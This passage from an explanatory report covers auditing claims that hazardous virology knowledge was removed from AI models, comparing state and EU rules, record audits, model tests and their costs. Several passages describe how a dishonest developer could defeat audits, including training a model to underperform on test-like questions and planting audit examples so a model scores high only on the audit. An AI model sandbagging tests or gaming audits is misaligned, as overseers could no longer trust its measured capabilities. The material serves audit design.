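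Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 appears to require a developer to hire anyone. BSA, a software trade association, noted in a letter written before the final vote on SB 813 that amendments had made this explicit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an earlier version of that bill, defines a covered audit as one that another state law requires. If the final text kept this definition, the auditors' duties will apply only once California requires such an audit.

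A developer could still ask a verification organisation to examine a removal claim. The organisation could choose to examine training records, test results or both, but the developer would decide what to hand over. If verification organisations agree on a method for checking removal, it might become a standard even if no law requires it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Its structure resembles that of the Illinois law, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies Illinois's compulsory audit as the most significant difference from the New York and California laws. Because New York does not require an audit, an outside auditor there needs the developer's consent to see any training record. DLA Piper (2026) sees the three states'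 laws as the beginnings of a national transparency standard, though for now that standard mostly concerns what companies publish about themselves.

The table sorts the main rules by the evidence they call for and by what happens to it.

| Rule | Type of evidence | Who can demand training records? | Must anyone verify them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Both | The Commission, if it needs them to assess compliance | No |
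| EU public summary | Documentation | Same as above; anyone can read the summary | No |
| EU evaluation duty for systemic risk | Test results and records of the tests | Same as above | No, but the AI Office may test the model |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Both | The company's auditor, if reasonably necessary | Only as far as the compliance audit requires |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on the audit | No auditor, without the developer's consent | No |
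| New York RAISE Act | Mainly documentation | No auditor, without the developer's consent | No |

### What developers say they removed

Developers' claims about removal are usually short. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), hosted on the website of the AI-testing non-profit METR, lists "training data filtering" among its safety measures, next to staged access to the model. To check such a claim, an outsider would need the details described earlier for a filtering record, such as the filter's target and miss rate.

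Under the same framework, the developer decides whether to release a model by comparing its measured risk with set risk levels. Much like the EU's code, the framework treats filtering as one way to lower that risk. It says that independent outside assessment "may inform decisions", which leaves the developer free to do without it.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists its filtering steps, but none of them targets virology, so an outsider who confirmed them all would learn nothing about whether virology was removed. The developers of two biological models were more specific. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes. Biologists classify viruses by their hosts, so anyone with the training data could search it for genomes that should have been excluded. The rule alone doesn't show how many sequences were mislabeled or unlabeled, or what the model can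 still infer about these viruses. The developers of ESM3-open reported a test result along with their filter, the drop in the model's accuracy on viral mutations. This is the easiest of these claims to check, because an outsider who has the weights can repeat that kind of test without the training data, but it wouldn't confirm which sequences the developers left out.

All of these claims concern filtering. An unlearning run would be harder for outsiders to assess if the developer published only the final model's weights, because they would have no earlier model to compare it with. They could try to bring the knowledge back, but they couldn't tell how much the 300 steps had changed the model.

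Penalties for false statements may encourage companies to be vague. A company that only removes duplicates can truthfully say that it "filters training data", whereas a single good test could disprove a claim that a filter catches 98 per cent of hazardous virology papers.

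## How can record audits and model tests be combined?

An auditor who has both the training records and the finished model can use each to decide where to look in the other. One reason Choi and colleagues gave for verifying training data is that an auditor can target an examination better after learning how much data the developer used and whether it included texts that teach a particular hazardous skill. An auditor also has a reason to inspect a particular part of the record if the model unexpectedly answers a hazardous question.

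### From the record to the questions

Documents that barely passed a filter are a good place to look for what it missed. If the hypothetical developer deleted every document with two or more listed terms, these are the documents with exactly one. If it used a classifier, they are the documents that scored just below the threshold.

A filter can let through many near misses, which are documents that the term list flags but the classifier passes. Under the weak filter of O'Brien and colleagues, the term list flagged about 8.3 million annealing documents, and the classifier let about 3.9 million of these through. The researchers also replaced the deleted documents with near misses to keep the share of scientific text about the same, which gave the model more of them to learn from than deletion alone would have.

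Nobody can read 3.9 million documents, so the auditor can sort them by score and have experts read the few thousand closest to the threshold. The experts write a question about each hazardous fact they find. They also need two sets of questions for comparison, one about facts that appear only in deleted documents and one about invented facts. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* calls for controls that no model can have learned, because an aggressive test can produce answers that look like recovered knowledge.

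Suppose the auditor asks 200 questions of each kind, and the model correctly answers 45 per cent of the near-miss questions but 27 per cent of those about deleted documents. A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance, so the filter's threshold was probably too lenient. A general exam might include only a few questions on the same facts and miss the problem.

The unlearning log is useful in the same way. An auditor can compare the forget set with the rest of the virology in the training data and ask the model about papers the developer left out of the forget set. The starting checkpoint shows which questions the model could answer before unlearning, and these are the questions a recovery test needs.

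An auditor can also use the data and settings in the record to train a smaller comparison model in the same way but without the near misses. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), an audit of unlearning in fine-tuned models, concludes that a score near chance is not evidence of forgetting until a reference model establishes what counts as chance. The audit required each unlearned model to lose the traces of having trained on the data, to change specifically on that data and to stay useful, all in the same run, so a model with general damage couldn't pass. None of the approximate methods tested met all three conditions.

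Questions based on the record cover only what the record lists. If the developer secretly trained on virology papers, those papers will not appear among the near misses, so the auditor also needs questions from people who have never seen the record.

### From an unexpected answer to the data

Suppose the invented developer's model correctly answers six questions about one laboratory method, even when the auditor rewords them. The auditor first searches the training text for the method. If it appears in documents that passed the filter, the record was accurate but the filter failed. The auditor can then look for similar documents and write more questions.

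If the search finds nothing, it may have missed a paraphrase, the model may have inferred the method from ordinary biology, or the developer may have trained on undeclared text. The saved checkpoints can help distinguish between these explanations. The auditor asks all 1,000 checkpoints the same questions and records the probability each assigns to the right answers. This takes little computing, because loading a checkpoint takes longer than answering a few dozen short questions.

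If the probability jumps in a single segment, the auditor replays that segment and tests the replayed weights with the same questions. If the jump appears again, the model learned the method from declared text that the search missed. If it doesn't, something other than the declared text probably caused it. In principle, this could expose a few dozen added papers even when the weights as a whole match closely enough to pass. No published audit seems to have tried it, so nobody knows how sensitive it is.

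A slow rise over the whole run could mean that the model is piecing the method together from ordinary biology, or that the developer spread undeclared papers thinly over every segment. Exact replay of a few random segments would distinguish the two, because every segment with added papers would fail the replay.

All this requires the developer to be able to find the right files when asked. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that organisations practise this with proof drills. A team picks one recent case in which an AI system influenced a decision and assembles its record within a set time, perhaps 72 hours. The record covers what the system received and produced, which version and settings were in force, where the main inputs came from and who approved any changes. Failing to produce the record doesn't prove wrongdoing,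 but somebody has to fix the gap and repeat the drill.

Bouzoukas writes about decisions such as how urgently to treat a customer's complaint. For a training run, the auditor could name one segment each month and ask for its data, settings, checkpoints and notes on any restarts. If the developer discovers in the second month that it has been saving checkpoints without the Adam optimizer's running averages, it can still correct this.

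### A combined audit of the invented developer

Suppose the invented developer hires the auditor before training begins. The audit could then go as follows.

1. Before training, the developer commits to the filter, the filtered data, the starting weights and the settings. The auditor fixes the pass marks and the effort to spend on each test. A separate team starts writing questions without seeing the term list or the data.
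2. After pretraining, the developer commits to all the checkpoints. The auditor runs the memorisation test on every segment, replays 100 segments chosen at random and has experts read the near misses.
3. After the unlearning run, the developer commits to the final weights. The auditor replays all 300 steps and checks that they end in those weights.
4. The auditor now chooses the questions, some from the separate team's set and some based on the near misses, and tests the final weights.
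5. The auditor runs recovery tests on the model and on any compressed copy that customers will use, and gives the comparison model the same treatment.
6. The auditor traces unexpected answers through the checkpoints and replays the segments they point to.
7. The auditor compares the hash of the certified weights with that of the model in use, and repeats the tests after any change.

The protocol from Luck and colleagues also reveals the questions only after the final commitment. They calculate that with 10,000 fresh questions, a model that meets the threshold would fail less than 1 time in 1,000, and a model more than 4 percentage points beyond it would pass less than 1 time in 1,000. At about $48 each, 10,000 expert questions would cost about $480,000. With 868 questions, the auditor has to accept a wider margin or more wrong verdicts.

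Luck and colleagues also require the audit questions to be independent of the training data. An auditor who bases questions on near misses, the documents that barely passed the developer's filter, deliberately breaks this rule. The developer knows which documents these are and could train the model to fail questions about them. The score on these questions also doesn't estimate how much hazardous biology the model knows overall, because the auditor chose them from where the filter was weakest. The auditor should therefore report the near-miss and independent scores separately and apply the main pass mark to the independent questions. A high score on the near-miss questions is still evidence that the removal failed.

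The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* also recommends keeping the scope of the claim fixed and reporting failed tests separately from missing ones. If the hypothetical developer has lost the checkpoints for 40 segments, the auditor must list those segments as untested, because removing them from the scope would make the missing tests look like a pass.

### What two passes are worth

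An example with invented numbers shows how much an auditor gains from a second check. Suppose half of all removals succeed and half fail. A record audit passes 95 per cent of the successful removals and 30 per cent of the failed ones. A failed removal can pass the audit if, for instance, an honest developer accurately documented a method that doesn't work. A model test passes 90 per cent of the successful removals and 20 per cent of the failed ones.

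Out of 1,000 sound removals, 950 pass the record audit, and 855 of those also pass the test. Out of 1,000 failed removals, 300 pass the record audit. If the two checks err independently, the test passes 20 per cent of these 300, or 60. The probability that a removal is sound after passing both is then

855 / (855 + 60) ≈ 93%

But the failed removals that get past the record audit may also be the ones that get past the test. If 60 per cent of the 300 pass it, that makes 180, and the probability is

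855 / (855 + 180) ≈ 83%

The test alone would have given 900 / (900 + 200), or about 82 per cent, so in the second case the record audit adds only about one percentage point, although the certificate lists two passes. Both checks are as accurate as before. The test still passes 200 of the 1,000 failed removals, but 180 of those 200 also pass the record audit.

The table gives the probability that a removal is sound for each combination of results.

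| Result | Errors independent | Errors correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both | 93% | 83% |
| Passes the record audit, fails the test | 28% | 44% |
| Fails the record audit, passes the test | 24% | 69% |
| Fails both | under 1% | under 1% |

The mixed results depend heavily on the correlation, which an auditor will rarely know, so it makes more sense to look for the cause of a mixed result. A record audit that failed because one checkpoint was corrupted is very different from one that failed because the developer listed false data.

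Assuming a 50 per cent chance that the removal was sound is also optimistic for many unlearning methods, because fine-tuning often brings the knowledge back. If only 1 in 10 removals were sound, one that passed both checks would have a 61 per cent chance of being sound if the checks' errors were independent, and about 35 per cent if they were correlated.

### Why both checks can miss the same thing

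Record audits and tests often start from the same definition of the hazard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP for both the filter's terms and the test, and some of the papers behind the terms were ones the question writers had used. Suppose crop diseases belong on the list of hazards, but neither the papers nor the questions cover them. The filter would leave the topic in the training data, and the test would not cover it. An auditor could confirm that the filter ran as described and that the model scored close to chance, and still miss whatever the model knows about crop diseases.

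The project's other tests have the same gap, because the 1,000 extra questions and the training text for the recovery test came from the same collection. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to define the boundary of hazardous knowledge and used the existing exam as their target. Their results are good evidence about the topics in WMDP and weaker evidence about hazardous biology in general.

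A test can share a source with the filter and still be demanding. For example, fine-tuning a model on the papers that define the filter is a demanding test for the topics in those papers. But an outsider would find it hard to separate the questions from the filter because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, WMDP does not identify the paper each question came from.

A dishonest developer can create the correlation deliberately. Luck and colleagues did so in their attack on audits with known data, mostly using decision trees, which are much simpler than language models. They put the audit examples into the training data with the right answers and surrounded them with near-copies given wrong answers. A model trained on this data could score over 99 per cent in the audit and under 30 per cent on fresh examples. They point out that adding a proof of training would not expose the trick, because the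 training took place exactly as recorded.

A developer could do something similar with knowledge removal by deleting only the papers that the public exam questions draw on. The training record would be accurate and the exam score would fall, but the model would keep the rest of its virology knowledge.

Both checks can also examine the wrong system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor's conclusion is true of one model but not of the company as a whole. A company typically keeps many versions of a model, including internal research models and copies adapted for particular customers, and a certificate for one version doesn't cover the others. The certified model's behaviour can also change, for example if the company connects it to a search engine that supplies the missing virology knowledge.

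Repeating the same kind of test doesn't solve this. *Governing AI Forgetting* assumes that an auditor's inspections are independent and that a single failed inspection is enough to declare a violation. If each inspection has a 20 per cent chance of passing a failed removal, the chance that three independent inspections all pass it is only 0.8 per cent. But if the only hazardous knowledge a model still has is about crop diseases, it will pass all three exams if they all leave out that topic.

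Independently written tests would help more. The test writers should start from a list of possible harms instead of the developer's papers, and should not see the term list or the forget set. They should use sources such as textbooks, laboratory manuals and texts in other languages. O'Brien and colleagues trained mainly on an English web corpus, but other developers train on many languages, and an English term list would miss most of a Chinese paper. If better questions meant that 40 per cent of the failed removals that passed the record audit also passed the test, instead of 60 per cent, confidence that a removal had worked after passing both would rise from 83 to 88 per cent.

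An auditor can also measure the correlation instead of guessing it. The auditor prepares small models with known faults, such as a filter that misses one topic or an unlearning run that only hides the answers, and puts them through both checks. The auditor then finds what share of the faulty models that pass the record audit also pass the test, and uses that share in the calculation. The faults have to resemble real ones, and the people who run the checks must not know which models are faulty.

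### Three ways to divide the effort

An auditor with a limited budget has to decide which check to do first. The table compares three designs for the invented developer's model, priced at $2 per processor-hour and $48 per new question. The costs of recovery tests are based on the 17 hours on two processors that O'Brien and colleagues report for their fine-tuning attacks. All costs exclude salaries, storage and any slowdown from making the training reproducible.

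| Design | What the auditor does | Approximate cost | What a careless developer can still get wrong | What a dishonest developer can still hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records first, with spot-checks | Memorisation tests, 100 random replays, full replay of unlearning, 100 questions, one recovery test | $8,000 | A well-documented filter or unlearning method that doesn't work | Extra papers in one segment |
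| Tests first, records on demand | 868 questions, ten recovery tests, replay of five suspicious segments | $42,500 | Knowledge that the questions don't cover, and records that turn out to be missing | A model that underperforms on tests, and a false record that nobody asks for |
| Both in full | 868 questions, ten recovery tests, replay of everything | $73,000 | A hazard that neither the filter nor the questions cover | Later training, or a different model for customers |

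Auditing the records first is the cheapest of these designs, but its spot-checks are weak. A model that guesses every answer on a 100-question test has a 95 per cent chance of scoring between about 17 and 33 per cent. A careless developer whose filter missed one topic would probably pass, because its records are true and few of the questions concern that topic.

An honest but careless developer benefits more when the tests come before the record audit, because its mistakes are usually already in the record and the auditor can use a surprising answer to find them. This works only if the developer has kept the record. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* points out that testing outputs needs no such preparation. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* argues that even retraining from scratch can't demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer. A developer that retrained its model but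 kept no evidence would have only the test results to offer.

Testing the model first and opening the records only after a surprising answer has a serious weakness if the developer is dishonest. The developer's best strategy is then to prevent surprises, for example by training the model to underperform on anything that looks like a test. A few random replays make this strategy unsafe, because the auditor may then open any segment even without a surprising answer. The developer must also commit to its records before the tests. Otherwise it can wait for the auditor's request and invent records that explain the answer.

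For a model of this size, an auditor would probably get the best value by running the full tests and adding the memorisation tests, the 100 random replays and the full replay of the unlearning run. These additions cost about $3,600, less than a tenth of the cost of the full tests. Replay makes up more of the cost for the largest models, because its cost grows with the training run and the cost of writing questions doesn't. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the Illinois law, replaying the whole training run would cost over $130 million at the same prices, and replaying a tenth of the segments would cost $13 million. An auditor of such a model would have to rely much more on tests, cheap checks of the record and a few well-chosen replays.

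Telling developers in advance how much inspection to expect may help. *Governing AI Forgetting* models a regulator that gets better results for its money by announcing its level of inspection than by keeping it secret, because the operator adjusts its behaviour to the announcement. The model concerns the deletion of personal data and assumes that the operator calculates its own advantage, so it fits a dishonest developer better than a careless one. The auditor would announce only the number of segments and questions, and would keep secret which ones it had chosen.

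*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a broad version of the combined design, in which a lead auditor brings together evidence about a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. The auditor examines more of each when the audit must give greater assurance. Evidence about governance helps an auditor decide how far to trust a document, for instance by showing who wrote it and what they stood to gain. The proposal describes this as a long-term vision. In December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, and most assessments covered a single point in time. Luck and colleagues show that a cryptographic audit can also combine the two kinds of evidence, with a single proof that a model came from the declared training and reached a set score on the auditor's test.

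Drug manufacturing shows when light testing of a product is reasonable. Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so a manufacturer can't test every tablet it sells. Before selling a medicine, it runs the process under the planned conditions and tests many samples to show that the process reliably produces tablets of the required quality. After this process validation, it can test a small sample from each batch, provided that it monitors conditions such as temperature and mixing time and repeats the validation after an important change. Relying first on records, with spot-checks of the model, would likewise require trials showing that the filter or unlearning method works on similar models. Without those trials, even a perfect log can't show that the method works. Developers also have less reason than drug makers to test lightly, because testing a copy of a model doesn't use it up, and the results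 hold for every other copy with the same weights.
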